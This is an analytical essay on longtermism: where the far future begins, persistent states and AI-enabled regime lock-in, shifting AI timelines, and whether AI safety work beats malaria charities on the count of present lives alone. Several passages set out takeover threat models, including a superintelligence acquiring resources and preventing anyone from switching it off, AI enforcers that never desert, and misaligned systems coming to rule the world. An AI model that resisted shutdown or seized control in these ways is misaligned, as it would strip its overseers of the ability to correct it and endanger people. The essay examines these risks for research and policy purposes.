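Suppose campaigners win a constitutional reform that does the same amount of good each year. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that the campaign stops making a difference, either because a later government repeals the reform or because one would have passed it by then anyway. About 61% of the campaign's expected benefit comes after the first hundred years, and less than 1% after the first thousand. For a project like this, the choice between a hundred years and a thousand matters even if the future is vast.

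Tarsney includes this kind of decay in a comparison between two ways of spending $1 million. One grant pays for public health work and yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (a year of life in full health counts as one). The other raises the probability that humanity survives the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone worked on nothing else for those thousand years, they could raise that probability by at least one percentage point. The grant buys 20,000 of the 10^16 hours of work available, so its share of that increase is 2 × 10^−14, or two chances in a hundred trillion. Tarsney deliberately chose assumptions unfavorable to longtermism, and he regards this estimate as far too low.

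Events after the year 3022 can cancel even this small gain. A later catastrophe may destroy the civilisation that the grant helped to save. Or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity had it died out, so the grant made less difference than it seemed to. Tarsney calls both "exogenous nullifying events" and assumes they occur at a constant combined annual rate, so the probability that the gain is still in place *t* years after 3022 is e^(−rate × t).

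He then considers two futures. In the first, humanity stays on Earth and produces six billion quality-adjusted life years every year, roughly as it does now. Multiplying this by 2 × 10^−14 gives the survival grant an expected gain of 0.00012 life years annually, so the gain must last more than 80 million years on average to match the health grant. That requires the rate of nullifying events to be below about 1.2 in a hundred million per year, which Tarsney considers extremely demanding.

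In the second future, humanity spreads to other stars in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and each star supports 300 million people. The survival grant is the better choice if the rate is below 0.0135% a year, or about 1.3% a century. Tarsney finds this plausible but not obvious. Thorstad thinks this expansion is unrealistically fast. If settlers need a thousand years to build up each colony before moving on to the next star, five light years away, the rate must be almost ten times lower for the grant to be better.

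Whether the long-term future starts in a hundred years or a thousand has little effect on these comparisons. At the break-even rate in the second future, the grant's expected benefits peak about 22,000 years after 3022, so they count as far-future on either definition. Where the survival grant loses, starting at a hundred years instead of a thousand would add only nine centuries of benefits, which is little when the gain must last for thousands or millions of years.

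Tarsney's conclusions become more favourable to longtermism once he allows for uncertainty about the numbers. A one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity settles the stars, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that, if it does, the yearly rate is one in a million or lower, are enough to make the survival grant at least 47 times as good as the health grant. But this advantage rests on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs, multiplied by a tiny probability that the grant makes any difference. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to be uneasy about this, though he doesn't regard it as fatal. The more optimistic assumptions that he considers reasonable would make the problem much less severe. If the $1 million bought a one-in-ten-billion improvement in humanity's chances and life in the Solar System became a hundred times more valuable, the survival grant would be better at a rate as high as 0.6% a year,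 even if humanity never settled the stars.

He also concludes that longtermists should probably think in thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions. He thinks reducing extinction risk may be a better bet than reforming institutions, because later generations can more easily undo a reform or carry it out themselves.

### Discounting future welfare

Pure time discounting produces the same kind of decay, but it reduces how much a benefit counts instead of how likely it is. At 1% a year, a benefit a hundred years away counts for 37% of its full value, and one a thousand years away counts for about 0.005%. If each year brings the same amount of welfare for a very long time, those percentages are also the shares of total discounted value that come after a hundred years and after a thousand, so most of the value is in the near future on either definition. At the same rate, a million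 years of humanity at ten billion lives a century, or 100 trillion lives, counts for about as much as ten billion lives today.

At a lower rate, the choice of date can matter again. At 0.1% a year, 90% of the value lies beyond a hundred years and 37% beyond a thousand. At 0.01%, the far future has at least 90% of the value on both definitions, although people in the very distant future have almost no weight. Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that at this rate the interests of people today are more than 10^43 times as important as those of people a million years from now.

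Few philosophers accept such a discount on welfare. Riedener asks us to imagine that the universe freezes at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. A man who planned to buy his partner a birthday present still has as much reason to buy it, although the birthday is now a thousand years further away. If so, the mere passage of time does not make a benefit less important. Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey, John Rawls and Derek Parfit also criticised pure time discounting.

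Some discounting instead reflects uncertainty about whether the people who would benefit will ever exist, and this kind is much less controversial. Thorstad points out that a high constant risk of extinction already achieves much of what opponents of longtermism want from a time preference. Anyone who has multiplied future welfare by the chance of survival has already applied this discount, and would count the same risk twice by discounting for it again.

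A different defence is that people may care more about those close to them, and that later generations are more distant relations. Riedener doubts that this can discount the future enough, because people still owe a good deal to complete strangers, and a descendant in a million years is no more distant than a stranger alive today. Helping a quadrillion strangers would outweigh nearly everything else.

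Riedener nevertheless thinks people may care less about the far future, for reasons that don't depend on the date itself. Life in a million years may be so unlike ours that nobody today can genuinely appreciate what is good about it, and helping such distant people may add less meaning to a life than helping contemporaries. He applies these reasons to people living ten thousand or a hundred thousand years from now, and counts people of the next couple of centuries among our "contemporaries". Someone born in 2150 would be a contemporary in his sense but part of the far future on the hundred-year definition.

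## Near events with effects in the far future

The threshold date applies to effects, and the event that causes them can happen at any time. An AI catastrophe in 2036 would fall in the near future, but if humanity would otherwise have had a long future, then on an impersonal view nearly all of the loss would come after 2126. That part of the loss would be the same if the catastrophe came in 2066.

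Engineers who design a nuclear waste store to stay sealed until the year 3000 are trying to prevent a leak centuries from now. The word "longtermism" suggests this kind of effort to influence distant events, but it can also mean caring about the long-term impact of events that may be quite near. People who debated AI safety and longtermism in 2022 drew this distinction. Greaves and MacAskill's definition covers both kinds of work, but their main examples (asteroids, pandemics and AI) are dangers that could arrive within decades.

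Critics often object that nobody can foresee what will happen in 2200. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to steer events that far ahead, but someone trying to prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s has to foresee the catastrophe and have some reason to think its consequences would last. The term "existential risk" is similarly ambiguous about timing, since it means a risk to humanity's long-term potential. The threat may arrive next year, although most of that potential lies in the distant future.

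AI safety can be a longtermist cause even if the danger is only ten years away, because a near event can affect the far future. Some people argue otherwise, but they confuse the date of the event with the date of its effects. A near danger adds a reason to act, because it threatens people now alive, and it does not weaken the far-future reason. However, a huge far-future loss does not prove that AI safety needs longtermism. A fire in a maternity ward would also prevent many descendants from being born, but we don't need to count them to justify installing sprinklers.

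### Persistent states

A near event matters in the year 5000 only if its effects last that long. Greaves and MacAskill describe how they could. Imagine every condition the world could be in at a single moment as a point on an enormous map, so that history is a path across it. A persistent state is a region of the map where the path, once it enters, has an extremely long expected stay. An action today has lasting effects if three things are true:

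1. There are at least two persistent states, and they differ significantly in value.
2. The world is not yet in any of them, but might settle into one in the foreseeable future.
3. The action changes the odds of settling into a better one.

The expected benefit is the change in probability, times the yearly difference in value between the two states, times the number of years they last. Suppose an action raises the chance of the better state by one in a million, the better state is worth a million extra good lives a year, and both states would last a million years. The action is then worth a million lives in expectation, only a hundred of them in the first century.

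Extinction meets the conditions easily, because the chance that humans would evolve again is tiny. Greaves and MacAskill's best-documented example is asteroid detection. NASA's Spaceguard Survey began in 1996, and by 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. They assume that a ten-kilometre asteroid impact would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would let people cut that chance by a twentieth. Under these assumptions, and with their restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives, the survey saved 0.05 lives per $100, twice as many as bednets. An asteroid could strike in any year, but nearly all the benefit in this calculation comes after the first century.

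In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill argues that such calculations overstate the loss. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. On this view, preventing extinction mainly changes who lives here. If the replacements would be as good as humanity, he suggests, preventing extinction might be worth 75% less. That reduction would make the asteroid survey half as good as bednets on the restricted estimate, though still far better on the main one.

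AI takeover is harder to assess. A superintelligence with its own goals would have reason to acquire resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, so Greaves and MacAskill think it might eliminate humanity or suppress it permanently. But it might then build a large civilisation, perhaps across many stars. Since the universe would not be empty, the far-future case against a takeover depends on the AI civilisation being worse than a human one, which some writers dispute. MacAskill argues that people who think nobody can predict how good different civilisations would be can have a far-future reason to prevent an empty universe, but not to prevent an AI takeover. They would still have reason to prevent a takeover because it might kill people.

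Humans could also set up a persistent regime themselves. In MacAskill's example, a dominant government writes a constitution, trains an AI system to enforce it, and gives that system control of the army and the police. The government stores copies of the system in many places so that no accident can destroy them all. Whenever there is doubt about what the constitution requires, the government starts up an original copy and asks it. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

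### Whether AI could make a regime permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) examines why past regimes did not last. Foreign armies overthrew some, including Hitler's "thousand-year Reich", which fell after twelve years. Leaders died, and their successors had different ideas. New technologies helped new values spread, as printing helped Protestantism. Some governments fell because their own soldiers turned on them or stood aside.

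They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove each of these causes. A dominant institution could preserve its values in AI minds, protect the data from corruption with error-correcting codes, and rely on AI systems that never desert. They conclude that such an institution could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

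Finnveden and colleagues discuss what would be feasible and say little about whether anyone would do it. They are fairly confident that the values could be stored and the institution defended. They are less certain that AI systems could keep learning about the world without their values drifting, although a regime willing to give up scientific and economic progress could avoid much of that problem. Immortal rulers may matter less than one might expect. The paper cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. If that is right, an army that cannot mutiny would help a regime last more than an immortal ruler would.

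MacAskill argues that lock-in is fairly likely. Once people can design their successors, he writes, a dictator may not need to spy on citizens, because the citizens will have been designed to approve of the regime. If star systems prove much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely. A government could also gain permanent control in stages, securing its power for ten years, using those years to secure the next twenty, and using those to secure forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

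He expects the variance in the value of the future (roughly, how widely the possible outcomes differ in value) to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will happen. In a comment on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, his short summary of the essay, a reader argued more simply that social values change largely because technology, the economy and the population change. If those changes speed up and then slow down greatly, values will settle too, so it is important to reach a good state before the slowdown.

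In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's case. He argued that it depends on one power with stable values taking over everywhere, which could plausibly happen only through "foom", where a single AI system improves itself so fast that it overtakes everyone else. Hanson doubts that this will happen, and adds that aliens would end any monopoly on power in roughly a billion years.

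MacAskill's newer essay partly answers Hanson. Several powers could each lock in their own values if defence stayed much easier than attack, or if AI systems enforced treaties between them. But MacAskill acknowledges that past defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, have always been temporary. The point about aliens is weaker, because a regime that lasted a billion years would still have nearly all its effects in the far future, however that is defined.

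*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts the opposite, that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because autonomous systems will develop beyond any government's power to control, threaten or punish them, and automation will leave governments with many redundant and disaffected citizens. This is a good reason to doubt that dictators will get the obedient armies MacAskill describes, but a weaker reason to expect history to carry on as usual. Finnveden and colleagues think that if AI systems keep growing more capable and nobody learns to control them, misaligned systems will probably end up ruling the world, which would be a different kind of persistent state.

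Evidence from existing AI systems is more limited. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the money and labour that governments need for mass surveillance but does not create authoritarian practices. This supports one step in the argument for lock-in but does not show that any regime could become permanent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that early decisions about AI models, data and governance will shape what comes later, but that full global standardisation is unlikely because countries continue to regulate differently. These differences make a single worldwide lock-in less likely but do not rule out several regional ones.

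*Here Are The Pathways*, an online essay about threats of this kind, uses "lock-in" to mean that some feature of the world stays stable for centuries, millennia or longer. A dictatorship that lasted from 2035 to 2535 would qualify. Most of its harm would fall in the far future if that begins a hundred years from now, but only its after-effects would if it begins a thousand years from now. Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Position*, use "AI lock-in" differently, for a dependence on AI so heavy that people lose skills and cannot cope when the systems fail.

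The least certain step in the argument is the claim that people today can improve the odds. Greaves and MacAskill gave a numerical estimate of what AI safety spending would achieve, though it was their own guess. For the wider aim of steering values and institutions, MacAskill describes the proposals in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) as potential actions that nobody has vetted deeply.

### A century of change in ten years

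Short timelines also support a better argument against the hundred-year line. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. MacAskill thinks there is a more than one-in-three chance that such an explosion in AI capabilities begins within ten years.

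They estimate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold to sustain ten times the usual pace of progress for a decade, because ideas become harder to find and researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. They round this up to a thousand and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which raises the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

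The margin looks enormous, but it depends on extra researchers remaining useful. They also consider a model in which more and more of the remaining work consists of experiments that must run one after another. In that model, the same ten-million-fold increase gives only slightly more than the tenfold pace, and they concede that the case is no longer clear.

To show what such a decade might be like, they imagine the discoveries and events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the moon in 1929, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. People would not think any faster, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

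If this happens, 2126 may no longer mark what longtermists meant by the distant future. People might have to make decisions in the 2040s about property in space, the rights of digital minds and governments that could last for ever. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that a near-term explosion "turns far-future or sci-fi sounding issues into matters of near-term concern". They call the most important of these issues "grand challenges", a term they define so that an issue can qualify even for someone who values only the next few decades.

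One response would be to measure the threshold by change instead of years, so that the far future would begin once the world had changed as much as it does in an ordinary century. If progress continued at its usual pace for ten years, until 2036, and then became ten times faster, the next nine years would bring another ninety years' worth of change, and the far future would begin in 2045.

Moving the boundary closer to allow for faster change would capture Tarsney's reason for having one, which was that detailed prediction fails beyond it. From 2026, the world of 2045 might be as hard to foresee as the world of 2126 would otherwise have been. But the move would spoil the contrast between longtermism and ordinary charity. If a bednet bought in 2026 saves a three-year-old who lives to 70, 48 of her remaining 67 years will come after 2045, so most of the benefit would count as far-future. Even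 forecasters who shared the same values would disagree about which projects were longtermist, because someone who expected no acceleration would still put the boundary at 2126.

If the far future begins after a hundred years' worth of technological change, a catastrophe could prevent it from ever beginning. For example, if AI killed everyone in 2040, technological change would stop after about fifty years' worth, and the loss of trillions of later lives would count as a near-future effect. A regime that banned new technology would also stop the count. We could avoid this by counting the change that would have happened otherwise, but the threshold would then depend on a forecast of events that never happened.

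The long-term future is therefore better defined by a number of years than by how far ahead we can predict. A more distant period might even be easier to predict than a nearer one. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball's path is unpredictable while the wheel spins but the ball always ends up in one slot. If the world settles into a persistent state by 2060, some features of life in 2200 could be easier to forecast in 2060 than features of life in 2045 are today.

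Short AI timelines bring many of the decisions longtermists care about into the lifetimes of people now alive, but they do not shorten the effects of those decisions. If a permanent dictatorship began in 2035, someone who cared only about the years up to 2060 would count 25 years of it, and would consider it no worse than one certain to collapse in 2061.

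## How short AI timelines move the harm onto people now alive

The loss to the far future would be almost exactly the same whether AI ended humanity in 2036 or 2126. However, most of the people killed in 2036 would be people already alive today, compared with hardly any in 2126. The sooner we expect AI to become dangerous, the more of the harm we would expect to fall on people who already exist.

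### Who will still be alive

About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, and a little over 60 million die each year. For a rough estimate, suppose that annual deaths rise steadily to 90 million by 2056 as the world's population ages, and that about 5 million of each year's deaths are of children born after 2026. Suppose also that the average person alive today has about 45 years left, and that world population reaches 8.9 billion in 2036 and 9.8 billion in 2056. A full life table would shift the results by a few points.

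| Year of catastrophe | People alive in 2026 who are still living | Their remaining years of life still to come | Victims who were already alive in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 93% | 79% | 87% |
| 2056 | 74% | 41% | 63% |
| 2126 | well under 1% | almost none | well under 1% |

Remaining years of life fall much faster than the number of people, because the survivors grow older. A catastrophe in 2036 would take about 38 years from each of today's people still living, and one in 2056 about 25. Someone who thinks every death is equally bad would use the second column, and someone who measures a death by the years of life lost would use the third.

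### How the forecasts have moved

In 2022, people arguing about whether AI safety needed longtermism relied on a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. About three quarters of the people alive in 2022 would still be living in 2052.

Even that was once a bold forecast. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025) that arguing for human-level AI before 2050 used to require strong evidence. She cites an 8,500-word post from 2016 defending a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Toby Ord summarises the change in *Broad Timelines* (2026). Before ChatGPT, short timelines meant ten to twenty years, and long timelines meant no sign of AGI in the next thirty. Now many people with "long" timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

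Forecasts have also moved back and forth within a single year. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, built the *AI Futures Model*, which placed the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, had moved his median for that event from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.

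In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved the group's forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They relied on an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the speed-up. All the forecasters now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development.

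Others have moved in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The heads of AI companies gave near dates early. Ord quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly arrive by 2030. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman has set an internal goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

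Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's finding concerns the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this automation may come soon, but they expect the next step, AI that matches top experts in every field, to be slow because it needs data from outside AI research. METR's report contains no evidence about that step. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, lists other reasons progress could take longer. Skills learned on tasks a computer can check, such as coding, may not carry over to messier work, and a shortage of computing power for experiments may limit what automated researchers achieve.

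LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) run by the Forecasting Research Institute, expects AGI later. Its median date in a survey last spring was 2050, as Lee (2026) reports in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be graded. Lee objects that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, whereas LEAP defined it first.

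The events differ so much that their dates are hard to compare directly. The last column below shows how many people alive today would still be alive at each date, under the same assumptions as before.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Alive in 2026 and still living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human ones and no AI | Probably 2027 | 99% |
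| The same group, as Tadepalli reports | AI at least equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance by the end of 2027 | 99% |
| Wiblin, July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Plausible in 2028, but perhaps the mid-2030s | 98% to 93% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, in a copy from spring 2026 kept by the Longterm Wiki | First general AI system, judged by conversation, robotics and benchmark tests | August 2032 | 96% |
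| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | Median 2038 | 91% |
| Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, quoted by Ord | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 | 85% |
| LEAP panel, as Lee reports | AI that beats top-tenth experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 | 80% |

These forecasters disagree by more than twenty years, but at least four fifths of the people now alive would still be living on all their central dates. The AI Futures Project's repeated revisions matter even less here, because moving a date by five years changes that share by about four percentage points.

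Recent experience somewhat favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This makes LEAP's 2050 look late, though a forecaster who was wrong about 18 months of progress could still be right about how long the last steps take.

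A median also leaves out the forecaster's uncertainty. Ord gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. In an interview with Wiblin, he added that even a superintelligent system might need between six months and twenty years of experience, depending on the job, to perform at a senior level. If that lag delayed the dangerous period from 2030 to 2040, the share of today's people still alive when it began would fall from 97% to 89%, and the share of their remaining years of life still ahead would fall from 91% to 70%.

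### From a forecast to expected deaths

The danger to people now alive is the product of three numbers:

chance that transformative AI arrives within present lifetimes × chance of catastrophe if it arrives × share of present people alive at the time

The last number depends on the date, so we have to do the calculation separately for each period. For a short forecast, we can use the one Kokotajlo held earlier in 2026 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divides that forecast into American presidential terms. For a long forecast, we can use LEAP's median and make assumptions about the rest of the distribution. Suppose half the probability falls before 2050, centred on 2040, another 30% falls around 2070, and the remaining 20% comes after everyone now alive has died, or never.

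| Forecast | Period | Chance of arrival | Present people alive | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Before 2029 | 28% | 99% | 28% |
| | 2029–2032 | 35% | 96% | 34% |
| | 2033–2036 | 13% | 93% | 12% |
| | Later (treated as 2056) | 24% | 74% | 18% |
| | **Total** | | | **about 91%** |
| Long | Before 2050 (treated as 2040) | 50% | 89% | 45% |
| | Around 2070 | 30% | 56% | 17% |
| | After present lifetimes, or never | 20% | 0% | 0% |
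| | **Total** | | | **about 61%** |

Suppose the chance that transformative AI kills everyone is 5%, which is within the 1% to 10% range of the expert surveys that Greaves and MacAskill cite. The average person alive today then has a 4.6% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe on the short forecast and 3.1% on the long one. That is about 380 million expected deaths among people now alive on the short forecast and about 260 million on the long one. The gap is wider in years of life, with 3.9% of all remaining years lost on the short forecast and 2.1% on the long one.

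Both results are proportional to the chance of catastrophe, and the 5% used for it is the weakest number in the calculation. That chance may also depend on the timeline. In Forethought's note on short timelines, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue that the risk of AI takeover is probably higher if AI comes soon, because capabilities would rise faster and institutions would have less time to react. But they also point out that early AI is more likely to resemble today's systems, which learn from human writing and may therefore be unusually easy to align. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% on the short forecast and 5% on the long one, expected deaths would be about three times as high on the short forecast.

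The calculation also leaves out any good AI might do for the same people, which matters a great deal to someone like Bostrom. It gives the size of the danger but not how much of it anyone could prevent.

### If AI slows down

Suppose AI progress stalls, and a catastrophe that had seemed likely in 2036 now seems equally likely in 2126. The danger to people alive in 2026 almost disappears, but the expected loss of future lives barely changes. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives, with ten billion in each century, the delay would let about nine billion more people live before the catastrophe, or 0.009% of the total. Some other disaster might end humanity first, but even if that risk were 20% a century, the delay would reduce the expected loss by only about 18%.

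For smaller delays, each extra year takes a little under one percentage point off the share of present people at risk, and about two points off the share of their remaining years of life at risk. So the argument from present people can still hold if dangerous AI is delayed by ten years, and much of it can hold with a delay of thirty. It would fail if there were good reason to expect no dangerous AI this century. Many people expected that before ChatGPT, and anyone who agreed but still wanted to work on AI safety would have needed to care about future generations.

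Who counts as "people alive now" also changes over time. Someone deciding in 2046 about a catastrophe expected in 2056 would be in much the same position as someone deciding in 2026 about one expected in 2036, except that the people at risk would include many born since 2026. The argument from present people weakens only when the wait gets longer, so if the expected date keeps slipping by a year every year, the argument never gets weaker for those deciding at the time.

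Slower AI can weaken both arguments in another way. In 2026 it is hard to know which safety work would help with a system built in 2090, and people in the 2080s will be much better placed to do that work. Just as much would be at stake in the far future, but a donor today could do less about it.

### Whether to plan for short timelines

People who work on AI safety often conclude that they should focus on short timelines, because AI takeover is more likely in those cases, fewer people are preparing for them, and there will be no later chance to help if AI comes in 2027 and goes badly.

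MacAskill and Taylor think this leaves out two effects of longer timelines. Longer timelines allow money, researchers and knowledge to accumulate, and they affect how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover, and therefore how valuable it is to avoid one. MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, without considering how likely each is. For each date, they multiply their estimates of the chances that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values end up in charge, and that no serious errors of reflection or bargaining follow.

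| Automated AI research by the end of | Taylor's estimate | MacAskill's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% more in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's estimate, and 54% more on MacAskill's. The risk that a few people seize power is the main factor that lowers the 2027 figure, while the growing influence of authoritarian governments, especially China's, is the main factor that lowers the 2045 figure. Someone who could reduce takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 should therefore focus on 2027 only if she could reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if AI came then.

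MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work now probably meet that condition. Donors may not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively favour timelines of more than ten years. They don't trust the numbers much, and say the same exercise on another day could easily have put 2027 first.

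MacAskill and Taylor's estimates measure the value of the long-term future, so someone who counts only people now alive would get a different ranking. About 98% of those people's remaining years of life would still lie ahead at the end of 2027, 81% at the end of 2035 and 61% at the end of 2045. Preventing the same amount of extinction risk would then be worth about a fifth more in 2027 than in 2035, so timing would favour short timelines, whereas MacAskill and Taylor count it against them.

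*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, from the funding platform Manifund, recommends that large donors give away 30–50% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. MacAskill had suggested in a draft that such a donor might give away about 5% and invest the rest. Manifund expects philanthropic funding to grow faster than the returns on AI investments, partly because the future donors who believe in rapid AI progress already hold AI shares. If so, a dollar given now would make up a larger share of the field's funding than the same dollar invested and given later with its profits.

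Ord agrees that governments should prepare more for early AI, but he thinks the people already working on AI risk may have gone from hedging against early AI to betting on it. He puts the chance of transformative AI in the next five years at about one in five. Some of the most useful projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book, take about that long to have an effect, so he would have different people specialise in different timelines. He almost didn't write his book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, because he thought AGI might be too close.

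## What AI safety is worth if only people alive today count

In 2022 several writers in the effective altruism community argued that donors who expect dangerous AI soon could conclude that AI safety is the best use of their money without considering the far future, because AI may kill people who are already alive. But the same money could save people from malaria, which is cheap to prevent. Whether AI safety is the better use depends on the cost per present life saved, which is the money spent divided by the expected number of people alive today whose deaths it prevents.

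### Whether a near danger is enough

In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, Scott Alexander (2022) tells readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI", meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, "might kill you and everyone you know". He thinks longtermism rarely recommends anything different from a thoughtful concern for the short term. To make the two disagree, he had to invent a choice between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain, which he admits nobody is ever offered, and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth a hundred million lives, so someone who counts only living people would be indifferent, while a longtermist would much prefer to remove the risk of war.

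Alexander also gives a more realistic comparison. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves about 7,000 present lives in expectation. GiveWell researches which programmes save the most lives per dollar, and saving 7,000 lives through the charities it recommends costs about $30 million. So $30 million of safety work saves more present lives in expectation than the charities only if it cuts the risk by more than one in a million. Alexander thinks it probably would.

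Eli Lifland, who now forecasts AI timelines with the AI Futures Project, was less sure. He pointed out that $30 million for one in a million is the same rate as $3 billion for one in ten thousand. People were then proposing a fund that would aim to cut existential risk by one in ten thousand for $100 million to $1 billion. Alexander's break-even rate is only three times the upper end of that range, and estimates this rough are often wrong by more than a factor of three.

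In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* ("x-risk" is existential risk), Neel Nanda thinks most of the practical conclusions of effective altruism (EA) follow if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in his lifetime, or engineered pandemics at least a 0.1% chance. Nanda, who works on AI safety, puts the chance for AI at 10–20%. He does not really consider himself a longtermist. He gives distant future people much less weight than living ones, but says this makes almost no difference to what he should do.

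A 1% chance that AI kills all 8.3 billion people alive amounts to 83 million expected deaths. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, according to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025), so it would take nearly 140 years to kill as many. But Nanda doesn't estimate how much of the AI risk anyone could remove. At $4,500 a life, $1 billion spent on malaria and similar causes saves about 220,000 people. To match that at Nanda's thresholds, $1 billion would have to remove about a quarter of 1% of the AI risk, or nearly 3% of the pandemic risk. He compares the danger to that of bridges and planes, where we rightly insist on failure rates far below 0.1%. The comparison is limited because engineers know how to make bridges safer, while nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence safe.

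Richard Chappell's *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026) tries to assume as little as possible. He argues that superintelligence is only a matter of time and that we should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He adds that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and that people might gradually lose control even without a sudden leap in capabilities. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautions. If we assume a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, his 1% implies a 0.1% chance of extinction, or about eight million expected deaths.

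In a comment replying to the philosopher, an AI researcher who posts as fergusq argued that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade is far below 1%, because current systems cannot identify and learn the skills they lack. Even Ord's forecast of a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is far higher.

fergusq's other objections would apply even at 1%. AI companies, universities and governments already work on the problem, so it is not neglected, and research on a technology that does not exist yet mostly goes down side tracks. Short timelines weaken the second of these objections, because a dangerous system built in 2028 would probably resemble the models that researchers can study now. They do nothing to answer the first.

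Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at one in ten million. That is about 830 expected deaths, so even if $1 billion eliminated the risk, each life saved would cost $1.2 million. Grilo knows of no quantitative modelling that supports a higher figure. But someone who accepts Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI could reach Grilo's number only by giving such AI less than a one-in-two-million chance of killing everyone, and no modelling supports that figure either.

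David Mathers defended Chappell with a rough calculation. A 25% chance of human-level AI within a century, spread evenly, gives a 2.5% chance in the next decade. Even after cutting this by a factor of five, he thought the remaining 0.5% was worth worrying about. This supports Chappell's conclusion that AI risk deserves serious attention, but it doesn't show whether donations to AI safety are more cost-effective than donations to bednets.

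### Lifland's comparison

In August 2022, Lifland compared six kinds of work, assuming that eight billion people are alive and that future people don't count.

| Work | Main assumption | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk in general | The proposed fund meets its target | $125–$1,250 |
| AI risk | $3 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk | $375 |
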